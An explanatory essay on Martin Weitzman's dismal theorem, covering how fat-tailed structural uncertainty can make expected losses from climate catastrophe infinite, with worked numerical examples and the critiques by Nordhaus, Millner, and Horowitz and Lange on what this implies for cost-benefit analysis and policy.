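# Fat-Tailed Uncertainty and the Dismal Theorem: Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Handle Catastrophe?

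## What are cost-benefit analysis, expected utility and fat tails?

Economists and many governments use cost-benefit analysis to choose among public policies. They add up a policy's benefits and costs and compare the two. When the outcome is uncertain, they weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This works tolerably well for ordinary floods, road accidents and polluted air, but it may not work for catastrophes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that if people must learn the scale of a possible disaster from limited data, the expected loss can grow without limit. An analyst who accounts for uncertainty about the worst cases can therefore apply the standard formula correctly and still get an infinite expected loss. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, and economists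 have argued over it ever since, mostly in terms of climate change.

### Putting prices on gains, losses and deaths

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines the benefits of an environmental policy as what individuals would pay for the improvements it brings, and the costs as the dollar value of the resources it uses up. A policy passes the cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, even if some people lose by it. The rationale is that the winners could, in principle, compensate the losers. The guide states that the test ignores who gains and who loses, and treats it as one of several inputs to a decision.

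Cost-benefit analysis measures benefits by willingness to pay. For a society facing a catastrophe, this is the largest share of consumption it would give up to remove or reduce the risk. Consumption here means everything people use and enjoy, from food to medicine, and Weitzman measures it after subtracting climate damage.

Many policies reduce the risk of death, so analysts need a price for that too. They derive it from what people would pay to reduce small risks. In the EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. That sum is the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. It is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular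 person, since someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk may not have $10 million to pay to avoid certain death.

Official figures are of the same order of magnitude. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Agencies don't apply such figures in every case. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the EPA would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. In the dispute over catastrophe, the value is useful as a ratio to consumption. Weitzman takes the value of a statistical life to be very roughly a hundred times a person's annual consumption, and later uses this ratio to limit how bad a catastrophe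 can be.

### Expected utility and relative risk aversion

Suppose each person in a coastal country consumes $50,000 a year, and there is a 1% chance that a storm will cut everyone's consumption by half. A sea wall would eliminate the risk and cost $400 per person. Should the country build it?

Counted in money, the wall is not worth building, because it costs more than the expected loss from the storm, which is 1% of $25,000, or $250. But this assumes that a dollar is worth as much to people living normally as to people who have just lost half of what they had, and that is hard to believe. Economists therefore average utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the people in it. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. When outcomes form a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral.

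The utility function that nearly everyone in this dispute starts from is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η),

where C is consumption and η (eta) is a number called relative risk aversion. (At η = 1 the formula breaks down and economists use the logarithm of C instead.) Marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, is the slope of this function, C^(−η). So η measures how fast marginal utility rises, in percentage terms, as consumption falls: if consumption drops by 1%, marginal utility goes up by about η percent. The function has *constant* relative risk aversion because the same η applies at every level of consumption, for the rich and for the starving alike. That is convenient, and it is also a strong assumption.

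Weitzman suggests that 2 is a plausible value for η, based on studies in many different settings. The formula is then U(C) = −1/C. If today's consumption is set at 1, utility today is −1. The minus sign means nothing by itself, since only comparisons between utilities matter. Marginal utility is 4 times its current level at half of today's consumption, 100 times at a tenth, and 10,000 times at a hundredth. An extra dollar for someone at a hundredth of today's consumption therefore does as much good as $10,000 spread thinly over people living as they do now.

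In the sea wall example, expected utility without the wall is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01. With the wall, everyone is certain to have 0.992 of their former consumption, so utility is −1/0.992, or about −1.008. This is higher, so the country should build the wall. It would be worth paying up to $495 a head, the price at which the two options have equal expected utility. That is about twice the expected loss in money.

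If a worse storm, still with a probability of 1%, cut consumption to a hundredth of its normal level, the expected loss in money would rise only from $250 to $495. But expected utility without the wall would fall to −1.99, and willingness to pay would jump to nearly $24,900 per person, almost half of the country's consumption. The storm would account for about half of the expected utility, despite its 1% probability.

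The reason is that, with η above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Expected utility then stays finite only if probability shrinks fast enough, compared with how fast utility falls, as outcomes get worse. Weitzman mostly makes this comparison with marginal utility instead of utility, because the expected marginal utility of future consumption determines the price that people today would pay for one extra, certain unit of it. The exact conditions for a finite answer differ slightly between the two, but the comparison is much the same.

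### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is its far end, where the rare outcomes lie. A tail is thin if its probability falls at least exponentially, or if it stops at some bound. "Exponentially" means that each further step of the same size divides the remaining probability by the same factor. In the normal distribution, or bell curve, the probability falls even faster, because the factor grows with each step. A tail is fat if its probability falls more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is a power law, where doubling the distance divides the probability by a fixed factor, so steps of equal size remove a smaller and smaller share of what remains.

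*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference by comparing height, which has a thin tail, with wealth, which has a fat one. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the most probable split is that one has nearly all of it and the other has about $1,000. When tails are fat, an extreme total is more likely to come from a single extreme case than from several less extreme ones.

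Fat-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can look almost identical near the centre. The Student-t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Its tails get thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases, and the curve approaches the normal distribution. The table below gives the probability of a result at least a given number of units below the mean. The normal figures are Taleb's, and the others follow from the formula for a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom.

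| Units below the mean | Normal | Student-t, ten degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 790 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 20 | 1 in 3.6 × 10^88 | 1 in 930 million |

Hardly anyone would care about the difference at two units, but at ten units the Student-t makes the event about 10^17 times as likely as the normal does. The choice of unit does not explain this gap. One unit is exactly one standard deviation for the normal and slightly less than one for this Student-t, but even at ten full standard deviations the Student-t still gives the event a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

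### Fat in what?

People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because they define "fat" differently. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a reply to Weitzman, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2010) notes that the term has no generally accepted definition. One scheme he describes calls distributions that stop at a bound "thin", the normal distribution "medium", and only power laws "fat". Weitzman's definition of "fat" is different and includes some distributions that are not power laws.

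A bigger difference is which variable has the fat tail. Nordhaus's simplified version of the theorem puts a power law on the *level* of consumption, whereas Weitzman's fat tail is in the *logarithm* of consumption. Logarithms measure proportional changes, so a fall from today's consumption to a tenth of it counts the same as a further fall from a tenth to a hundredth.

Suppose first that the level of consumption follows a power law, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls below a tenth, a 1 in a million chance that it falls below a hundredth, and so on. Each tenfold fall divides the probability by the same factor, 1,000, so the tail is fat in the level but only exponential in the logarithm. With η = 2, marginal utility rises by a factor of 100 per step. The probability falls faster than that, so each step adds a tenth as much to expected marginal utility as the previous one, and the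 total is finite. With η = 4, marginal utility rises by a factor of 10,000 per step and the total is infinite. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how η compares with the thickness of the tail, and one might hope to estimate both.

Suppose instead that the logarithm follows a power law, so that doubling the number of steps divides the probability by 8. From ten steps to twenty, the probability falls by a factor of 8 while marginal utility, at η = 2, rises by a factor of 10^20. Marginal utility eventually outgrows the fall in probability at any constant η above zero, because it rises exponentially with the number of steps while the probability falls only as a power law.

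Taleb makes the same point about epidemics. The number of deaths in a pandemic can follow a power law with a tail so fat that its average is infinite, while the growth rate behind those deaths, which is measured in logarithms, has a thin tail. We can't assume that a property of one variable holds for the other. From here on, an unqualified "fat tail" means a fat tail in the logarithm of consumption.

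Consumption may also be lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. By Weitzman's definition, a lognormal variable is itself fat-tailed, but its logarithm has tails as thin as any in the table above. Nordhaus, citing work by the econometrician John Geweke, points out that expected utility is then finite for every value of η, *provided* the mean and variance of the bell curve are known.

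### Known risk and structural uncertainty

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces known risk, knowing the probability of every number but not where the ball will land. A gambler who suspects that the wheel is crooked, but cannot tell by how much, is also unsure of the probabilities. Economists call this structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the parameters of a distribution rather than about which outcome a known distribution will produce.

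Weitzman is most concerned with the scale parameter, which sets how widely outcomes spread. His climate example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, said climate sensitivity was probably between 2°C and 4.5°C but that it could not exclude substantially higher values. If climate sensitivity is twice as large as expected, the same emissions will eventually cause twice as much warming.

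Uncertainty about a distribution's scale affects its tails much more than its middle. Suppose an analyst believes a quantity follows a bell curve and is 99% sure that its standard deviation is one unit, but allows a 1% chance that it is three. Allowing for that chance raises the probability of a result two or more units below the mean from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 40. For a result ten or more units below, the probability rises from 1 in 10^23 to about 1 in 230,000. Almost all of that last probability comes from the 1% chance that the standard deviation is three, because the narrower curve gives such extreme results almost no probability.

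Two candidate scales still leave the tail thin, since both curves are normal. But if the scale can take any value, however large, with probabilities that fade slowly enough, the average over all the bell curves is no longer thin-tailed. In the standard textbook case, it is a Student-t distribution. Each new observation makes the very wide curves less credible, but no finite number of observations rules them out. The most informative observations about the tail would be catastrophes, which Weitzman notes are rare by definition.

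## What does the dismal theorem say, and how does it follow?

Weitzman states the dismal theorem in terms of expected marginal utility. An analyst can make this quantity as large as she likes by allowing for worse and worse outcomes, however much data a society has about its future consumption. The proof is easiest to follow if future consumption is lognormal.

### The price of one sure unit

The model has two periods, the present and a future that Weitzman places about two centuries away. Present consumption is set to 1. Future consumption, C, is uncertain, and the model uses its logarithm, Y = ln C. At Y = 0, people in the future consume as much as people today, at Y = −0.7 about half as much, and at Y = −4.6 about a hundredth. Marginal utility, C^(−η), becomes exp(−ηY), so it rises exponentially as Y falls.

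Suppose people today can give up some consumption to provide one small, certain unit to people in the future. How much should they give up? Each unit they sacrifice costs them today's marginal utility, which is 1. Each unit that arrives brings an expected gain of E[exp(−ηY)], where E stands for the probability-weighted average. If people care less about the future simply because it comes later, they multiply this gain by a factor β between 0 and 1. The most they should pay for a sure future unit is therefore

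β × E[exp(−ηY)].

Weitzman uses this price as his measure of what uncertainty about the future costs people today. The factor β matters little to the theorem. If people discount the future by 1% a year, β over two centuries is about 0.13, and 0.13 times infinity is still infinity. The examples below set β to 1.

### When the spread is known

Let Y follow a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The price then has a simple formula:

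E[exp(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

It is finite because, far below the mean, the probability density shrinks faster than marginal utility grows. At a distance x below the mean, marginal utility has grown in proportion to exp(ηx), while the density has shrunk in proportion to exp(−x²/2s²). Since x² eventually outgrows any multiple of x, the product of the two shrinks toward zero, and outcomes beyond a certain point add almost nothing.

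With η = 2 and μ = 0, people would pay exp(2s²) units today for one sure unit in the future. That price is 1.65 units at s = 0.5, 7.4 at s = 1, about 3,000 at s = 2, and about 66 million at s = 3. It is finite for every s, but it rises steeply as s increases.

Economists use the same formula to set discount rates. The interest rate it implies is δ + ημ − η²s²/2, where δ is the rate at which people discount the future only because it comes later. Weitzman remarks that thousands of books and articles are based on formulas of this kind. The dispute over climate policy at the time was largely about which value of δ is ethical, and most studies set s to zero.

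### When the spread must be learned

Now suppose nobody knows s. An earlier version of the paper, Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, works through this case in the most detail. The analyst starts with a prior, a description of what she believes about s before seeing any data. Weitzman gives it the form s^(−k). The usual textbook choice is k = 1, which favours no scale over any other, and a larger k puts less weight on large values of s. He defends the form on the ground that a decision shouldn't depend on the units of measurement, and only priors of this form have that property. (Strictly speaking, they are not probability distributions, because they don't add up to 1, but after a few observations the resulting beliefs do.)

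The analyst then sees n independent past values of Y. This is a stylised way to represent knowledge. Nobody has observed n past episodes of extreme warming, and Weitzman suggests thinking of each observation as the finding of one scientific or economic study. If v is the average squared distance of the observations from the mean, the probability of seeing such data, given s, is proportional to s^(−n) × exp(−nv/2s²). Multiplying this by the prior gives her new beliefs about s:

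s^(−(n+k)) × exp(−nv/2s²).

For large s the second factor is close to 1, which leaves a power law. A very wide bell curve can produce tightly bunched observations by luck. The chance that one observation lands in a given narrow band is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the chance that all n do is roughly proportional to 1/s^n. The data are therefore strong evidence against wide curves, but the strength of that evidence grows only as a power of s.

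The price, in contrast, grows as exp(2s²). Suppose the analyst has ten observations with a typical distance of 0.5 from the mean, and k = 1. She finds s = 50 about 10^20 times less credible than s = 0.5. But if s were 50, the price would be exp(5,000), a number with more than 2,000 digits. When she averages the price over all values of s, weighting each by its credibility, the result is infinite.

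The same result follows if she first averages the bell curves to get a single forecast of Y, which statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution. This forecast is a Student-t, with density proportional to

[1 + (y−μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2).

The Student-t distribution has n + k − 1 degrees of freedom by the usual count (the 2009 paper gives n + k), so k = 1 gives one per observation. At a large distance x below the mean, the density falls as x^(−(n+k)) while marginal utility rises as exp(ηx), so expected marginal utility is infinite for any η above zero and any finite n. A larger n only moves the point where the exponential growth outweighs the fall in density farther into the tail.

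Expected utility is minus infinity when η is above 1, for the same reason. At η = 1, utility is Y, which has a finite average here once there are a few observations, so expected utility is finite even though expected marginal utility is infinite.

### The theorem in general

The theorem does not require a bell curve. In Weitzman's general model, Y = μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shock can follow almost any distribution, including a bounded one, but it must have positive density near zero and a tail thin enough to keep the price finite whenever s is known. As before, the prior is s^(−k) and there are n independent observations. Relative risk aversion can vary with consumption, as long as it always stays above some fixed positive number.

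To get finite numbers, Weitzman adds a consumption floor D, at or below which he counts everyone as dead and things can get no worse. He derives D from the catastrophe value λ, the rate at which a society trades consumption for a lower probability of its own end, and a higher λ means a lower D. Marginal utility now stops rising once it reaches D^(−η). The theorem describes what happens as the floor gets lower:

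*For any finite n and k, the expected marginal utility of future consumption goes to infinity as D goes to zero.*

The 2007 version instead sets marginal utility below the floor D to zero. The theorem still holds, because outcomes just above the floor are enough to make the total grow without limit.

The proof works even with moderate shocks. Take a shock one standard deviation below the mean, and suppose that Z can produce shocks around that size. If the spread is s, log consumption is s below its mean, and marginal utility is proportional to exp(ηs). The probability the analyst assigns to large spreads falls only as a power of s, so marginal utility averaged over all possible spreads is infinite for that shock alone. The same is true of every other negative shock that can occur. The result therefore holds even if everyone knows that shocks never exceed two standard deviations, because the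 size of a standard deviation is still uncertain.

The result therefore depends on the prior's shape at very large values of s. Weitzman accepts that a prior falling faster than any power of s could make the limit finite. For the bell curve, the prior would have to fall much faster still, roughly as exp(−η²s²/2) or faster, to offset the growth of the price. He adds that the finite answer would then depend heavily on the prior's parameters, which the analyst would have to claim to know.

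Parts of this argument predate Weitzman. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that, with constant relative risk aversion, small changes in probability distributions or prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. By Weitzman's account, Geweke was also the first to give the example in which a bell curve of unknown spread becomes a Student-t and the expected value diverges. Weitzman later rediscovered it while working on asset prices. Michael Schwarz proved the general result about power-law tails in a 1999 Stanford dissertation. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Weitzman with combining the two results and explaining what they mean for the economics of climate change.

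### Where the infinity comes from

Weitzman describes a race between falling probability and rising marginal utility, but his papers don't work it out numerically. The figures here come from a separate calculation that uses a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, a mean of 0 and a scale of 0.5, and sets η = 2. The product of probability density and marginal utility at Y = −x measures how much outcomes near that point add to the price.

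This product peaks at x = 0.5, where consumption is 61% of today's, and then falls. It is less than a fifth of its peak at x = 2 and about a fortieth at x = 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, or about $340 a year for people who now consume $50,000. Beyond x = 5 the product rises forever. It passes its earlier peak just before x = 11, where those people would be living on about 90 cents a year.

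The two turning points occur where marginal utility grows at the same proportional rate as the density shrinks. Marginal utility grows at a constant proportional rate of 2 per unit of x. The density shrinks at a proportional rate of 11x/(2.5 + x²), which is below 2 when x is less than 0.5, above 2 between x = 0.5 and x = 5, and below 2 again when x is greater than 5.

In this example, outcomes beyond x = 5 have a combined probability of about 1 in 1.3 million. If the analyst sets the floor anywhere between 5% and 0.1% of today's consumption, she gets a price between 2.0 and 2.2 and sees no sign of a problem. Disasters that cut consumption by half, or even by nine-tenths, add only a finite amount to the price. The infinity comes from extending two formulas, the power-law tail and constant relative risk aversion, down to levels of consumption at which nobody could live. No one has observed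 how people value an extra cent when they have only 90 cents a year.

If a society is uncertain enough, the choice of floor starts to matter at less absurd incomes than 90 cents a year. When the scale is above about 0.87, the product has no dip and rises all the way from the best outcomes to the worst, because the density never shrinks fast enough to offset the rise in marginal utility. With a scale of 1, for example, the price is about 22 if the floor is at 1% of today's consumption and about 69 if it is at 0.1%.

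Computer simulations can easily miss the tail. Economists often estimate an expected value by drawing many random outcomes from a model and averaging them. With the scale of 0.5, a million draws would on average contain fewer than one beyond x = 5. Weitzman warns that such a simulation approaches the true answer only if the number of draws and the range of outcomes it allows both grow without limit, so more draws can't make up for cutting the worst outcomes out of the model.

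### More data or a lower floor

Accumulating data makes the problem go away if the floor stays fixed. As the number of observations grows, the analyst's beliefs about s converge on its true value, outcomes near the floor come to seem negligible, and the price approaches what it would be if s were known.

The table gives the price, calculated in the same way, for η = 2, a mean of 0 and a spread or scale of 0.5. With k = 1, 10 degrees of freedom correspond to 10 observations, and 100 degrees of freedom correspond to 100 observations.

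| Consumption floor, as a share of today's | Spread known | 100 degrees of freedom | 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.07 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.65 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.65 | 1.67 | 74 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.65 | 1.67 | 36,000 |
| No floor | 1.65 | infinite | infinite |

In each row with a floor, more data bring the price closer to 1.65. But in both columns where the spread is unknown, the price goes to infinity as the floor approaches zero. This happens much more slowly with a hundred degrees of freedom, where the price doesn't double until the floor is around 10^(−79) of today's consumption.

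Mathematicians call this pointwise but non-uniform convergence. For any given floor, some finite amount of data brings the price arbitrarily close to its true value, but the amount needed depends on the floor, and no finite amount is enough for every floor. An analyst who is confident about the floor can collect enough data. If she has no idea where the floor should be, a critic can always propose a lower one for which her data may not be enough.

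Similarly, for a fixed floor, moving the catastrophe further into the future brings β and therefore the price towards zero, but for any fixed date, lowering the floor still sends the price to infinity. Weitzman therefore argues that the dispute over discounting may be secondary to the question of how bad things can get.

The table also shows the limits of this argument. With a hundred observations that truly are independent draws from one unchanging bell curve, the price is 1.67 for any realistic floor, so the infinity in the last row doesn't matter in practice. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works when n + k is large enough relative to λ. His case about climate change depends on the claim that n and k are both small there, because the planet has never before received so much greenhouse gas so quickly. The theorem can't establish this, because it is a claim about the state of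 climate science.

### What Weitzman takes the theorem to mean

Many readers took the infinity as a sign that the model must be wrong. Weitzman (2009) answers them in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe, and that the infinity is easy to remove. An economist can bound utility, cut off the probability distribution, choose a prior that gives less weight to large spreads, or, as Weitzman does, add a floor based on the value of life. Each of these gives a finite number, but that number may be very large, and its size depends on exactly where and how the economist limits the tail, which is what people know least about. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) calls the infinity "a side show" that has distracted people from this sensitivity.

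On this reading, the theorem is about how far analysts can trust an approximation. When a distribution has a known thin tail, an analyst can choose a cutoff, ignore everything beyond it and know that the error is small. In the table, the value for a known spread is 1.65 at every floor. When the spread is unknown, no cutoff guarantees a small error. The ignored part is infinite unless something else limits it, in which case the answer depends on that limit.

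In his response to Nordhaus, Weitzman also restates the argument more simply, replacing the logarithm of consumption with the logarithm of the total welfare loss, which combines temperatures, damages, risk aversion, discounting and everything else. If that logarithm has a power-law tail, the expected loss is infinite almost by definition. He says that he cares more about the underlying ideas than the particular mathematics. The restatement is more general, but it leaves more to prove, because a fat tail in log consumption doesn't always produce one in the log of the loss. It does if η is constant and above 1, but not if utility has a lower bound, because the loss then can't exceed a fixed amount. The argument therefore depends on whether the welfare loss has a fat tail, which Weitzman says is extremely difficult to know.

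Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, and some economists account for this by adding a separate dislike of ambiguity to their theories. Weitzman suggests that this addition may be unnecessary where the possible losses are unlimited. In the table with ten degrees of freedom, not knowing the spread is enough to raise the price from 1.65 to 74 when the floor is one millionth of today's consumption, even though the analyst only maximises expected utility.

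Weitzman puts the burden of proof on economists who leave out the bad tail. He compares the theorem to general results such as the efficiency of free trade. Anyone who thinks such a result doesn't apply in a particular case is normally expected to explain why. In his view, an economist who models only the middle of the distribution should therefore explain why the tail makes no significant difference. In his response to Nordhaus, who had argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, Weitzman is more cautious. He grants that where the burden lies is a matter of judgement, and asks readers to decide which side makes the more restrictive assumptions.

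The cautious version is easier to defend. A general theorem shifts the burden of proof only if its assumptions are generally plausible, and critics dispute two of them: a prior that falls no faster than a power, and risk aversion that stays above zero down to zero consumption. Still, the theorem makes it hard to justify ignoring the tail merely because its probability is small. In the example, the probability beyond x = 5 was less than one in a million, but that figure alone did not determine how much the tail would contribute.

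Weitzman also argues for caution when a policymaker is unsure which model is right. If she gives a 50% chance to his fat-tailed model and a 50% chance to a critic's thin-tailed one, he thinks she should lean towards the policy implied by the fat-tailed model, because the consequences of wrongly ignoring it are so much worse. A homeowner does much the same by buying fire insurance when one adviser recommends it and an equally credible one calls it unnecessary. This is reasonable if the losses are large but finite. If they are infinite, however, even a one-in-a-billion chance that Weitzman's model is right gives the policymaker an infinite expected loss, so she would have to follow it just as closely as she would at 50%. For her confidence in the model to matter, Weitzman needs a floor or some other limit on the loss, and the strength of his argument then depends on where that limit lies.

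## Does an infinite expected loss tell a government what to spend?

The dismal theorem implies that people today should pay an infinite price for the first small, certain unit of consumption they send to the future. Economists call this price marginal willingness to pay. To draw up a budget, a government instead needs to know the total amount to send. That total can be modest even when the first unit is infinitely valuable, because each unit sent makes the next one worth less.

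### The first unit and the total

Suppose consumption today is 1. Two centuries from now, there is a 99% chance it will still be 1 and a 1% chance it will be 0. Set η = 2 and ignore discounting. The government can move any share of today's consumption to the future, and that share will arrive in either case.

The first unit has infinite value, as in the theorem, because people with nothing have infinite marginal utility and there is a 1% chance that they will exist. Once the government has sent 1% of today's consumption, those people have 0.01. Their marginal utility is then 10,000, or 100 after multiplying by the 1% probability. The table continues the calculation, with gains and costs measured in units of today's marginal utility.

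| Share of today's consumption sent | Expected gain from one more unit | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 1.00 |
| 1% | 101 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 4.90 | 1.11 |
| 13.35% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 4.00 |

The government should stop at about 13%, where the gain from one more unit no longer exceeds its cost. It should send 6.3% if the chance of ruin were 1 in 1,000, and 0.63% if it were 1 in a million. The first unit is infinitely valuable in all three cases, so its value doesn't help the government choose between 13% and 0.63%.

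Millner gives a short proof that this works in general. Let a be the amount sent and C the uncertain future consumption, and write U′ for marginal utility. The net gain from sending slightly more is

F(a) = β × E[U′(C + a)] − U′(1 − a).

At a = 0, the first term is infinite, so F is plus infinity. At a = 1, people today have nothing left, so the second term is infinite and F is minus infinity. In between, both terms are finite and change smoothly, and F falls as a rises because each unit sent makes future people richer and present people poorer. F therefore equals zero at exactly one value of a between 0 and 1, and that value is the best transfer.

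A sure transfer works because it sets a floor on future consumption. If the government sends an amount *a*, nobody in the future can have less than *a*, so expected marginal utility can't exceed *a*^(−η). The same reasoning shows that the best transfer is never more than 50% of today's consumption, however fat the tail. Once the government has sent half, future people have at least as much as present people, so another unit can't do more good in the future than it does now.

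Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, based their objection to Weitzman on this point, and the economist Larry Karp made much the same argument in 2009. The theorem is about the price of a sure unit, which is relevant only if someone can deliver one. Horowitz and Lange show that, in that case, a society should devote only a finite amount to protecting itself.

Karp also disputed Weitzman's suggestion that catastrophe makes discounting a secondary issue. By Millner's account, Karp found that the best transfer in a simple two-outcome example was about as sensitive to the discount rate as to the probability of catastrophe. Similarly, in the example above, discounting the future by 1% a year over two centuries lowers the best transfer from 13% to just under 4%, a bigger change than results from making ruin ten times less likely. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding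 the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, note that Karp's example has a thin-tailed disaster, so it refutes a general claim about catastrophes but doesn't settle what happens when the tail is fat.

The answer changes if the government must either ignore the 1% risk or pay a fixed price to remove it entirely. Ignoring the risk has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the government should accept any price short of all consumption, which makes its willingness to pay practically 100%. With the same beliefs, it would give up only 13% if it could choose the amount. Some of the disagreement about what the theorem implies comes from treating these two numbers as the same.

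### A theorem without a policy

Nordhaus's broader complaint is that the theorem contains no policies. Weitzman calculates how bad an uncertain future is, but not how any action would change it.

Nordhaus asks how a decision changes as an analyst includes rarer and rarer events. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in a hundred years by banning building within 100 metres of a fault, then repeats the analysis for much rarer earthquakes. If the distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, this is weak tail dominance. If it goes to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, this is strong tail dominance, and no best policy exists. The dismal theorem establishes strong tail dominance for an expected value, but Nordhaus points out that the best policy may still settle.

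His example is an asteroid. Suppose the expected loss from asteroids grows without limit as the analyst considers larger ones, but no policy can stop the very worst. Those impacts then do the same damage whatever the government spends, so they drop out of any comparison between budgets. The expected loss is infinite and the best policy is what it would have been if such asteroids didn't exist. (The government does have to compare its options outcome by outcome before averaging. If it averages first, every option scores minus infinity.)

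An infinite expected loss is therefore not enough to justify spending. The tail may still matter to climate policy, because cutting emissions plausibly affects the chance of extreme warming. Nordhaus also gives a version of the model in which the tail matters a great deal. In that version, policy is again all or nothing, either preventing climate change completely or having no effect, and the harm it would prevent has a Student-t distribution. Business as usual then has an expected utility of minus infinity, while effective policy leaves only ordinary uncertainty.

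Most real measures are neither useless against the worst outcomes nor certain to prevent them. Horowitz and Lange say that for these measures, the analyst must consider marginal utility and the return on spending together in each possible future. A sea wall that collapses in the very storms that leave people destitute may be worth little, even if expected marginal utility is infinite, because its value depends on how much it helps when people most need it.

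A way of transferring consumption to the future can be harder to handle if it fails partially than if it fails totally. Conte and Kelly report Horowitz and Lange's result that a planner with a sufficiently safe transfer method keeps some consumption for the present. As the method becomes less likely to deliver in bad states, the planner puts more into it, and eventually everything.

A small change to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose that people who would otherwise have nothing receive only a fraction R of what the government sends, and that R is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With η = 2, their gain from one more unit is R × (aR)^(−2), or 1/(a²R). The average of 1/R over that range is infinite, even if R is certain to be above 0, so one more unit always seems worth sending, however much the government has already sent. If R were instead equally likely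 to be anything between 0.1 and 1, the average would be about 2.6, and the best amount to send would be below 100%.

### When spending only changes the odds

Millner accepts the proof about sure transfers but thinks it has little to do with climate change. Cutting emissions makes very high temperatures less likely but doesn't guarantee anyone a given amount of consumption. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore lets spending change the probability distribution of future consumption, and asks whether the effect of slightly more spending on expected utility is finite.

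If extra spending has a finite effect on expected utility at every level of spending, cost-benefit analysis works as usual. If the effect is finite only above some level d, expected utility is minus infinity for any smaller budget. The government should then spend at least d, and the best amount is finite even though the first unit of spending has infinite value. If the effect is infinite at every level, no budget smaller than all available resources satisfies the usual condition for a best choice.

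Which of these holds depends on how quickly three things change as warming, T, increases. Millner assumes that at high temperatures consumption falls as T^(−γ), where γ (gamma) measures how steeply damages rise. With constant relative risk aversion above 1, the loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η−1)). He also assumes that the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g), where g is the tail exponent. Multiplying the loss by the density gives

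T^(γ(η−1) − g).

The total of such a power, added up over all temperatures to infinity, is finite only if the power is below −1. Expected utility is therefore finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Spending enters the calculation through g, since more abatement may make the tail fall faster. The effect of a small increase in spending contains an extra factor of ln T, but this doesn't change the condition because a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

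Millner takes the tail exponent g = 2 from a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity by the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. He first sets the damage parameter γ to 2, its value in Nordhaus's DICE model of the climate and the economy. The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), so expected utility is finite only if η is below 1.5.

We can split the temperature scale into doublings, from 5°C to 10°C, from 10°C to 20°C, and so on. Each range is twice as wide as the previous one but has a quarter of the probability density, so warming is half as likely to fall in it. At η = 2, the utility loss is four times as large, so each range adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous one. At η = 1.5, the utility loss only doubles, so every range adds the same amount and the total is still infinite. Below 1.5, the contributions shrink with each doubling and the total is finite.

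Millner suspects that damages rise more steeply than in DICE, where 5°C of warming reduces economic output by only 6.5%. Weitzman has estimated a γ of about 6.7. With that value and the same tail, η must be below 1.15. Weitzman's own suggestion of η = 2 is too high in both cases, since it would require a tail exponent above 3 with the DICE damages and above 7.7 with the steeper ones.

The policy implications depend on whether spending can raise g. Suppose g is 2 when carbon dioxide settles at twice its pre-industrial level, and stricter policy makes the tail fall faster. If η is above 1.5 and γ is 2, the government should keep the concentration below twice the pre-industrial level, because any weaker policy has an expected utility of minus infinity. In this case, the infinite expected loss gives a usable minimum for how strict policy must be.

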